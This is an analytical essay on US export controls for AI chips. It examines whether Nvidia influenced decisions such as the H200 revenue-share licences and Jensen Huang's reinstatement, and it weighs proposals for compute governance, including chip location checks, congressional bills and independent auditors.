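The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule would have placed countries in tiers under a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also added controls on certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The rule was meant to stop China from getting chips through other countries, but its limits also applied to friendly countries, including 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

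Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule without success, according to Fortune (2025), which cited the New York Times. Two trade associations, for chip companies and toolmakers, complained in a letter to President Biden (Virtualization Review, 2025). In a statement, Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "sweeping overreach", credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI, and looked forward to a return to Trump's policies.

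Governments also objected to the US export restrictions. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) quotes two European commissioners who argued that unrestricted sales to the EU were in America's security interest. In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the three ministers warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market.

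On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons, the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule placed in a second tier. The announcement also introduced guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, the use of American chips for Chinese models, and diversion.

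Nvidia clearly meant to change the policy, and the policy moved in its favour. The evidence that Nvidia caused the change is much weaker. The company made the same case to two administrations and got what it wanted only from the second, which had its own reasons to discard its predecessor's rule, and the complaints from Europe gave it another.

It is also hard to judge whether dropping the rule harmed the public. BIS dropped it in May 2025 and promised a replacement, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. By then BIS considered the risk of diversion through Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries high enough to add licence requirements for them. In hindsight, it could have dropped the planned limits on Poland in May 2025 and kept those planned for Malaysia. Capture would explain why it did not, but so would haste or a misjudgement of the risk.

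### From the H20 ban to a 25% share

Nvidia had designed less powerful chips for China, including the H20, to comply with American limits. The administration barred the H20's export in April 2025, a month before it dropped the Diffusion Rule. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, reports that the administration reversed the ban after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. By late 2025 Nvidia could also sell the H200 to vetted Chinese customers, in return for a 25% share. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance.

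| Date | Decision | Effect on Nvidia | Evidence of Nvidia's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Stricter | Nvidia lobbied against it and lost |
| April 2025 | Ban on H20 exports to China | Stricter | None |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule abandoned | Looser | Public opposition, alongside that of allies and other companies |
| Later in 2025 | H20 exports allowed for 15% of revenue | Looser | Nvidia and AMD agreed to the terms |
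| Late 2025 | H200 exports allowed for 25% | Looser | Huang negotiated the share with Trump |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access and five more countries | Stricter | None |

The H20 agreement is difficult to defend as a security policy. If the chip was too dangerous to export in April, giving the government 15% of the revenue did not make it safer, and if it was safe, there was no security reason for the payment. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, objected at the time that the government should not gamble with national security to raise revenue. A defender could answer that the risk was moderate and the money made it worth taking, but then the size of the payment should reflect the risk.

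Trump and Huang bargained over the H200 percentage. Huang told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that Trump began at 50%, that he himself suggested 15%, and that Trump then decided on 25%. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift". His testimony is unusually direct evidence of a company's influence, since few chief executives describe under questioning how they bargained with a president over a licence.

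It is better evidence about the size of the government's share than about the decision to allow the sales. Huang says Trump already saw the sales as an opportunity for the United States. If so, Nvidia may have reduced the government's share without having to persuade the president of anything else. AMD also received the H20 terms, despite its far smaller share of the accelerator market, so a company did not need Nvidia's dominance to get them. But AMD may have benefited from what Nvidia had already negotiated.

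Lobbying budgets are a poor guide to influence here, because the most important conversation was between Jensen Huang and Trump. Photographs published with the Associated Press's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) show Huang in Beijing with Trump and Xi Jinping in May 2026 and at the White House with other AI executives that September. A small chip designer waiting for BIS to approve its status has no such access. Access makes influence possible, but Carpenter and Moss would still want evidence of what the access changed.

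Companies applied to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%. The rest may include pending applications. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, about four times the median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. If all the licensed chips had arrived, even stopping all smuggling would have done little to limit China's computing power.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law, some approved buyers were added to the list only after their licences had cleared, so BIS did not necessarily ignore it.

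Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export-control law to release the numbers. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) also alleges that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales. This is the committee's description of applications, not a finding that anyone smuggled chips, but it comes from the president's own party.

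Meeks wants documents and further testimony from Nvidia and senior officials. Messages showing that officials judged the H200 sales harmful but approved them to please Nvidia would be strong evidence of capture. If the messages instead showed that officials found Nvidia's arguments convincing after weighing them against the intelligence, that would point to persuasion.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

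The case for selling Nvidia's chips to China starts with CUDA, the company's software environment. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips have little reason to rewrite their programs for Huawei's. Huawei then has less revenue to spend on better chips and learns less from demanding customers. Washington also keeps the option of cutting off supply in a crisis, since Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect works only on a country that still uses the hub.

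Some evidence supports this. Nvidia had an estimated 54% of the Chinese accelerator market in 2025, despite years of restrictions and strong political support for Huawei. Huawei's own share depended largely on dies from TSMC, so China's main substitute was less independent than it looked. Huang told the House committees that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year. Even part of that could fund a great deal of research by Chinese chipmakers.

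Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales in China in 2026. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). More buyers had American licences by then, but their purchases faced scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

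In August China approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) concludes that the deliveries came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken over the market. Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China that month, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

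American licences cannot create dependence if the Chinese government refuses to let its companies become dependent. Washington's conduct gave Beijing good reason to refuse. A Chinese company that planned around the H20 lost its supply in April 2025 and regained it only after Nvidia agreed to pay Washington. Any sensible buyer would then have looked for a second supplier. Buyers also know that their dependence is useful to Washington because Washington can stop the sales.

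Nvidia's arguments are also in tension with one another. In its licence applications, it argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology, a position Huang defended in the Senate, as Mollman reports. Chinese companies might still depend on it, since they care more than an army does about cost and convenient software, but the Pentagon regards several of them as linked to the military. Huang told the House that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips and would defer to the government on military uses, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Officials therefore had little reason to rely on Nvidia's assurances about the Chinese military.

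The poor results do not prove that Trump's decision was corrupt, or even foolish at the time. In late 2025 an official could reasonably have expected Chinese companies to buy as many H200s as they could get. The dependence argument is strong enough to leave real doubt about whether the licences moved policy away from the public interest. It would be more convincing if the government had set the number of licences according to their effect on Huawei, or published any target for dependence.

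### How a revenue share changes enforcement

If all 580,000 licensed H200s had shipped at an assumed $30,000 each, sales would have come to $17.4 billion and the US government's 25% share to about $4.4 billion. The government would have received $2.6 billion at Huang's opening offer of 15% and $8.7 billion at Trump's 50%. It receives nothing if BIS refuses a licence or Beijing blocks the delivery.

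An official with no share in the revenue should approve a sale when its benefits to the country, B, exceed its expected harm, H. With a share s of the revenue R, the condition becomes:

B + sR > H

Suppose a $1 billion order would bring $50 million in benefits apart from any revenue share, and cause an expected $200 million of harm to national security. Without a share, the official should refuse it. With a 25% share, the total benefit rises to $300 million and the official approves it, although the expected harm is the same.

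Counting the $250 million as a benefit is sound if the estimate of harm is sound, because the public does receive the money. But nobody can measure the harm with much confidence, and it may appear years later under another administration, whereas the payment is certain and arrives soon. Officials who want the revenue have a reason to choose a low estimate. If the true harm in the example were $400 million, the revenue share would have led them to grant a licence they should have refused.

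A revenue share also reduces the company's gain. On a $100 million order with a 70% gross margin, Nvidia's profit falls from $70 million to $45 million. Nvidia then has less reason to push for the sale, but the government has more reason to allow it, which weakens the regulator's usual check on the seller.

The share might also improve enforcement, because a smuggled chip earns the government nothing, which gives officials a financial reason to stop smuggling and steer buyers to licensed sales. Governments likewise tax cigarettes and prosecute people who smuggle them. However, legislatures set tobacco taxes in public and apply them to every seller, while Trump and Huang agreed on a percentage in private. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so the legal basis of such a payment is doubtful.

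A government shareholding in Nvidia would create a wider conflict of interest. The government's 25% comes only from licensed sales to China, but a shareholder gains from every sale, including one to a questionable cloud company in Singapore, and loses money when prosecutors fine Nvidia. If the government owned 10% of Nvidia, it would indirectly bear $100 million of any $1 billion fine it imposed, in addition to any fall in the value of its shares. Trump said in early December 2026 that he had considered taking a stake, and White House officials reportedly regarded the idea as serious, although he had not yet raised it with the company.

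### Huang's removal and return

Huang's reinstatement is the strongest evidence of government influence over Nvidia. He resigned in November 2026 after reports of several affairs, including one with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese asset. Nvidia's board accepted his resignation unanimously, and on 17 November its chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

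Five days later, Trump publicly called for Huang's return, saying it would be best for the company and the country. The board reinstated him the next morning, again unanimously. It said its confidence that he posed no security risk was based on "input from senior levels of the United States government" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump said he had convinced the board. He also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

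Investors also favoured Huang's return. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply after he resigned, and were up roughly 34% by midday on the day he returned. Elon Musk and many technology founders had campaigned for him, and one analyst thought the board had no choice. The directors could therefore have changed their minds to protect shareholders, with government reassurance removing the main objection. Their own statement suggests that the government's part was more than trivial, but nobody can tell how they would have voted without its involvement.

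Corporate governance experts were mostly critical. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins told the Associated Press that it was "crazy" to give in to pressure to rehire an executive who had hurt the company's reputation. Another expert accused the directors of a "lack of courage", according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026).

Carpenter and Moss wrote their test for industries that steer governments. Applying it to a government that steers a company would require showing that officials deliberately used their power over the company for something other than that power's public purpose. Trump's action and intent are public, but an improper purpose is harder to establish, since a president may honestly believe that a change of leadership at Nvidia threatens the economy.

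The intervention still matters for enforcement. The Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed while the president was publicly vouching for Nvidia's chief executive. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, had reportedly opened a civil inquiry into Nvidia's disclosures. Investigators can ignore a president's opinion, but they may worry that doing so would hurt their careers. Huang now owes his job partly to the president, who decides the terms on which Nvidia may sell to China. If officials ask for something improper, he has less room to refuse than he had before November.

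The White House also took an interest in Huang's testimony on 1 December. Government lawyers sent his team guidance urging him to consider how public disclosure might affect foreign policy and national security. They did not claim executive privilege, and Huang's lawyer said they had not told him to withhold anything. Any administration might send such a message before testimony about talks with a president. But Huang repeatedly said he could not remember details, so the committees could not easily tell whether the guidance had affected his answers.

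### The measures that went against Nvidia

The events of November 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that Nvidia controlled its regulators. The administration restricted the overseas data centres that buy Nvidia's chips and required licences for five countries where business had been growing quickly. BIS listed Megaspeed on the same day that the board reinstated Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Members of both parties then questioned Huang for two days in total. Earlier, in April 2025, an administration that Nvidia had openly welcomed banned the H20.

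These measures rule out complete control by Nvidia, but not influence over timing or particular decisions. Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the remote-access rule came after lawyers, journalists and members of Congress had described the gap for years. Most of the action against Nvidia followed the scandal over Huang's private life. If it took a scandal to produce rules that the evidence already supported, Nvidia may have benefited from the delay, whether or not it caused it.

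The November rule is also consistent with a government that profits from licensed sales. It narrows the other ways of obtaining the chips, and none of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists ends the H200 arrangement. Concern about diversion explains the rule at least as well. Both motives support the same policy here, but they would conflict over a licence for Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and more powerful generation. Huang has said that Nvidia would "of course comply" with a 25% share on those chips too.

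Congress has opposed Nvidia more reliably than the executive has. Mast published the licensing data while his own party held the presidency, and Elizabeth Warren, who called Huang's reinstatement "reckless", is about to take over the Senate Banking Committee. Congress does not issue licences or collect the 25%, so its members have less to lose by offending Nvidia.

On the evidence available by early December 2026, the H200 licences come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. Nvidia sought better terms and got them, and the sales conflict with the purpose of the controls unless the dependence argument is right. But there is no proof that Nvidia's influence, rather than Trump's own wish for revenue and trade, caused the decision to allow the sales. Any capture would also be weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the controls still block many of the chips Nvidia would like to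 sell.

### HSBC and the importance of one firm

Size can also protect a company in an industry with thousands of members. In December 2012 the Justice Department reached a settlement with HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. HSBC's American bank had failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from its Mexican affiliate, and drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank. HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges for five years and then dropped them.

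A conviction could have done much more damage than the payment. If a national bank is convicted of money laundering, American law requires a hearing on whether to revoke its charter, and other institutions might stop dealing with the bank before the hearing. In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some institutions had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might harm the national or even the world economy. Two months later he told the House that banks were not "too big to jail". In 2016 Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that senior officials had overruled the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists, who had recommended prosecuting HSBC.

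Fear of the consequences is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense unless the bank deliberately encouraged that fear. But the fear gives a large company protection that a small one lacks. Versobank, the Estonian bank with unusually large cross-border payments, lost its licence in 2018, and its closure did not threaten any other country's economy. Both banks were in the same crowded industry, so the number of banks cannot explain why the authorities treated them so differently.

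Nvidia is important in a similar way. The news of Huang's return helped raise the S&P 500 by about 5%. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge Nvidia would have to consider pension funds and the wider economy, as Holder did with HSBC. That concern would remain even if Nvidia had twenty smaller competitors, as long as investors and data centres still relied on it as heavily.

The number of competitors matters more for penalties that wouldn't destroy a company. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to violating American sanctions and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. New York's banking regulator also suspended some of the bank's dollar clearing for a year. BNP Paribas survived, and its customers could send the affected payments through other banks. A one-year suspension of Nvidia's exports would hurt its customers much more, because Nvidia supplies roughly 86% of the world's accelerators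 and no other company could replace that supply within a year.

Governments have been much more willing to restrict an indispensable supplier than to punish it. The Netherlands has kept ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, from selling them to China since 2019. ASML can still sell them elsewhere, so the ban leaves the company healthy and most of its customers supplied. For much the same reason, Nvidia's size did not prevent the H20 ban or the November rule. A criminal conviction or a general suspension could threaten both the company and its customers' supply, and a sole supplier knows that the government would hesitate to use either.

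## Proposals for dividing duties among the layers

Governments hesitate to use their harshest penalties on a supplier that nobody can replace, so it matters which companies are given the duties. Most proposals by researchers and legislators start from a single layer of the supply chain.

### Four roles for the companies that run data centres

Heim and colleagues would give duties to "compute providers", meaning clouds and companies with large AI data centres of their own. They propose four roles:

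- **Securing.** The provider protects a developer's model from theft, for example by keeping hackers away from its weights.
- **Record keeping.** The provider stores data on how much computing power each large customer used, so that investigators can later link a harmful model to the company that trained it.
- **Verifying.** The provider checks facts about the customer, such as whether a training run was large enough that the developer had to report it.
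- **Enforcing.** The provider refuses service to a developer that lacks a required licence.

Cloud providers already do much of the security work for commercial reasons, and their billing systems hold most of the relevant records. Verifying what customers do is harder. A provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the work uses. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot yet confirm what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A law that requires safety tests would therefore need someone other than the cloud provider to check them.

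The proposal separates keeping records from reporting them. In most cases the provider would keep the data and report it only after finding a violation or receiving a legal demand. Only something like a very large training run might require an automatic report.

Heim and colleagues write that providers able to support frontier AI are far fewer than banks. Each provider serves several developers, and a threshold based on computing power excludes nearly all of its ordinary customers.

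They expect the duties to have little effect on competition, since they would apply only to large facilities and workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They acknowledge that American and British competition authorities were already examining the ties between cloud providers and AI developers, and they leave a full analysis to others. On cost alone, they are probably right. If the checks on a $100 million training run cost $1 million, the developer pays 1% more, which is unlikely to decide who can compete.

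Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, so it would be keeping records on itself. Applying the rules to internal use creates the duty, but there is still no second company to carry it out.

Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and have also invested in it. Suppose a cloud provider owns 10% of a developer worth $200 billion, and stopping a training run would lower the developer's value by 5%. Enforcing a rule by stopping the run would cost the provider $1 billion in share value, plus the lost rent.

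A cloud provider that competes with its customer has the opposite incentive. It could tell from its records when a rival had started a large training run and roughly how big the run was. If it could also suspend the rival on suspicion of a violation, even a mistaken suspension could give its own models a month's lead. Google could have both incentives with Anthropic, because it has invested in Anthropic and competes with it.

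It therefore seems reasonable to expect the duties to have a limited effect on compliance costs, but not on the power of cloud providers. Fixed thresholds would limit this power by leaving providers little to decide. A developer suspended by a provider it competes with would also need a quick way to appeal to someone else.

### Hardware as the point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly for acting on hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas AI chips are physical goods that inspectors can find, sellers can withhold and regulators can count, and very few companies make them. A government could use these properties to learn who is building large AI systems, direct computing power towards useful projects, or enforce restrictions. The paper also suggests an international registry to which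 chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer.

The same paper warns that badly designed controls could harm privacy and the economy and centralise power. Computing power is also a poor measure of how dangerous a small, specialised model is, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed for any given capability. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small amounts of computing power and reviewing the controls regularly. Their warning about centralised power applies strongly to a registry, because whoever runs it would know which companies and countries depend on which chips.

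Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical of hardware controls. It argues that people will circumvent any single point of control, mainly through smuggling and better algorithms. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals, partly by using memory better. Chatham House proposes combining thresholds on training computing power, limits on who can query a finished model and at what scale, and checks on who can reach advanced systems through the cloud. Allied governments would have to apply these controls together, since evaders look for gaps between national rules.

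DeepSeek supports this argument less than it first appears to. Chatham House accepts that export controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. A company that does well with few chips might do better with more. A control can be worthwhile even if people partly evade it, as with the ban on EUV machines.

One lax cloud company could also defeat all three controls, because the same company might measure the training run, limit the queries and check the customer. A developer with smuggled chips in its own building would not need a cloud company. Chatham House's political argument is more convincing. Most of the world's AI infrastructure belongs to American or Chinese companies, so the controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing wants them to.

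### How a location check works

A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends using the two together. It favours checks based on communication delay, and finds that a software-only version looks feasible and fairly cheap to add to chips in the near future.

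In a check of this kind, a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of *t* seconds puts an upper limit on the distance *d*:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. If the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be across the border in Johor, a chip that is actually in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

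A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can never seem nearer to the landmark than it is. The check fails if the smuggler extracts the secret key and puts it in another device close to the landmark. It can also fail to clear a chip that has not been smuggled if the chip's network connection is slow.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also prefers these "pings", backed by physical inspections. It concludes that they would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but not trivial cost. It also argues that the pings' shortcomings have received too little attention. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes further, arguing that tracking does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips.

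Inspections matter because most alerts could be false. As a hypothetical example, suppose smugglers have diverted 20,000 of 2 million chips abroad. The system flags 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 2% of the rest because of repairs, storage or bad connections. That produces 19,000 correct alerts and 39,600 false ones, so only about a third are right. Chips sit together in data centres, so inspectors would visit far fewer than 58,600 places, but they would still spend much of their time on honest customers.

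CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first and have BIS pick the best after a trial period. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. Without such a rule, a registry's record of a chip could become outdated at the first resale, when the original seller no longer has a reason to track it.

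### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require location checks under American law. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several mechanisms that would satisfy it, including periodic inspections at the approved site, certifications by an American company that all its chips are accounted for, and pings from a landmark server. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported advanced chips.

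*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, though Rehman has no legal training. The unopened servers at Megaspeed show how much an inspection depends on what the visitor gets to see.

According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers from constant government surveillance, but it also lets a seller decide whether the evidence against its own customer is credible.

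Industry has disputed whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If his account is right, Congress heard a more pessimistic view in public than Nvidia, the largest company concerned, held in private, though smaller chip designers may have found the task harder.

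Lawmakers have been pressing for three other bills, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, the Remote Access Security Act concerns rented computing power, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips.

The Chip Security, MATCH and AI Overwatch acts have come closest to passing. By July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three, and senators planned to add them to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Politico reporting cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

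Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, drawing partly on Bloomberg, that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill at the time of the report. By this account, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Negotiators have also softened the MATCH Act, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

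The 30-day window deals most directly with capture. A president could still agree terms with Nvidia in private, but members of Congress could reject the resulting licence. Members might face heavy lobbying. Faisal reports that in 2025 Nvidia campaigned, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

### An international body on the FATF pattern

All these bills depend on one government. Heim and colleagues think many countries would need to adopt their own scheme, because otherwise developers would move their work to places with weaker oversight.

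In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) propose an organisation that would certify countries. It would set standards for overseeing AI and judge whether each state's regulators met them, much as the FATF judges how states supervise their banks. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states.

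The threat to withhold chips could be powerful because so few countries make them. It would also give those countries great influence over who gets a certificate. The United States could reward an ally with a lenient review, and China would have little reason to accept a verdict that decided its access to Nvidia's products. A poor rating could also hurt honest companies, as FATF listings did when banks closed the accounts of customers across whole countries.

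Trager and colleagues also use aviation and shipping bodies as models. Those bodies started with narrow tasks, and a body for AI could do the same. States could agree on how to count chips and inspect data centres before they agreed on which AI models were dangerous.

The proposals differ in whom they would bind and who would supervise.

| Proposal | Who would carry the duty | Who would supervise |
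|---|---|---|
| Four roles for compute providers | Clouds and owners of large AI data centres | A national regulator, in the United States the Commerce Department |
| International chip registry | Chip producers, sellers and resellers | The body that runs the registry |
| Layered controls | Mainly AI developers and clouds | Allied governments under shared rules |
| Chip Security Act | Exporters of advanced chips | The Commerce Department |
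| AI Overwatch Act | Chip sellers and the officials who license them | The Commerce Department, with a congressional veto |
| MATCH Act | Makers of chipmaking equipment | The Commerce Department, with allies under pressure to match it |
| Certification of countries | States, which would then regulate companies | A new international organisation |

### Which layer should do what

Several layers have to share the duty of refusing a sale. ASML and TSMC have the most power to refuse, but they are too far from the user to single out one company. A particular buyer can be kept from getting accelerators only if every designer, server maker and reseller turns it away, and each loses money by doing so. The government should therefore name the customers that nobody may supply, and require a licence in doubtful cases so that the seller does not have to decide. This arrangement works less well if the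 government earns a share of the sale, as it does with the H200.

*Identifying the customer* belongs mainly with the data-centre operator, which signs the contract and sends the bills. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, argues that cloud providers should run bank-style checks and pass the results to the government. The essay says this is compatible with privacy because the government would not see what customers were computing. The November rule has since required some of these checks, but no general reporting.

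An operator with only one client has a strong incentive to accept what that client says. Server makers should therefore also ask about the end user before shipping the machines. Neither can do much to identify the owner behind a well-disguised shell company unless governments provide reliable ownership records.

*Tracking the chip* has to start with the designer, because only the designer can build a secure check into the hardware and its software. But CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which could support audits by the US government. This requirement makes the tool less voluntary but leaves Nvidia in charge of it.

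*Measuring use* is only practical inside the data centre. For rented chips, a regulator can compare the cloud provider's billing records with the customer's own figures. For a company that trains models on its own chips, an outside auditor would have to take the cloud provider's place. The auditor can use electricity records as an independent check, because the power company has no stake in the model. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a site that draws 100 megawatts can run at most about 71,000 of them. These records indicate the scale of the computing but not its purpose.

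*Reporting to government* should be a duty at every layer that handles the chips, because companies at each layer see different things. The trigger should be numerical where possible, such as a set number of missing chips, so that prosecutors would not have to prove what the company suspected.

Someone also has to analyse the reports. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, so too many reports could do more harm than good. BIS is also part of a department that promotes American exports. A separate office for analysing reports, like the financial intelligence units that receive reports from banks, would have less reason to ignore bad news about an important exporter.

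### Safeguards against capture

An audit is less reliable when the auditor depends on the company being audited. Van Loo's example is Facebook's power to replace its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had a sample of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

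This is good evidence for assigning auditors to data centres in the same way, at least for counting chips or reading meters. It is weaker evidence for having them verify ownership, where there is nothing physical to measure a second time. Auditors also benefit from evidence that the company cannot control. American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some high-risk chip shipments, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

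Giving duties to several independent layers guards against a single lax or captured company. The support for this is individual cases, such as Megaspeed, and arithmetic, which together are weaker evidence than an experiment. Extra checks also slow down honest buyers, and a company may do less if it assumes the next company will catch any mistake.

Publishing enforcement records can change companies' behaviour. *Regulation by Shaming* (Matthew Johnson, 2020) found that when the US workplace-safety agency issued a press release about a serious violator, compliance at other workplaces improved as much as it would have after 210 inspections. Publicity might have less effect in export enforcement, because a smuggler with a front company has little reputation to lose, although a large server maker does have a reputation to protect.

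Johnson's study is about deterring companies and does not cover how to expose officials who favour them. To expose favouritism, outsiders need to know which licences a government granted and which cases it did not pursue. Congress has had to use special legal powers to get this information. Representative Mast used them to publish the China licences, and Senator Elizabeth Warren used them in July 2026 to demand information about enforcement on AI chips, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Commerce could instead publish the number of applications, approvals and penalties every quarter, and delay releasing names if an investigation required secrecy.

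Some evidence also supports whistleblower rewards. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined fraud cases at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where people who reveal fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Still, an employee at a server maker can see things that no customer form would reveal, and a reward of 10% of a $200 million fine would be $20 million.

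Rewarding whistleblowers with a share of fines would do little about capture by a government. If an official improperly pressures a company to drop a customer, or delays a listing to please a trading partner, nobody pays a fine that could fund a reward. Officials who report such conduct need protection from dismissal and a way to reach Congress or an inspector general.

When several states supervise a company, it is harder for any one government to misuse it, as the Dutch have shown by resisting some American demands on ASML. But each state may also wait for another to act, as happened with Danske Bank's Estonian branch. The European Union has since created a joint anti-money-laundering authority, which will directly supervise about 40 high-risk financial firms from 2028. It is too early to know whether this arrangement will work better.

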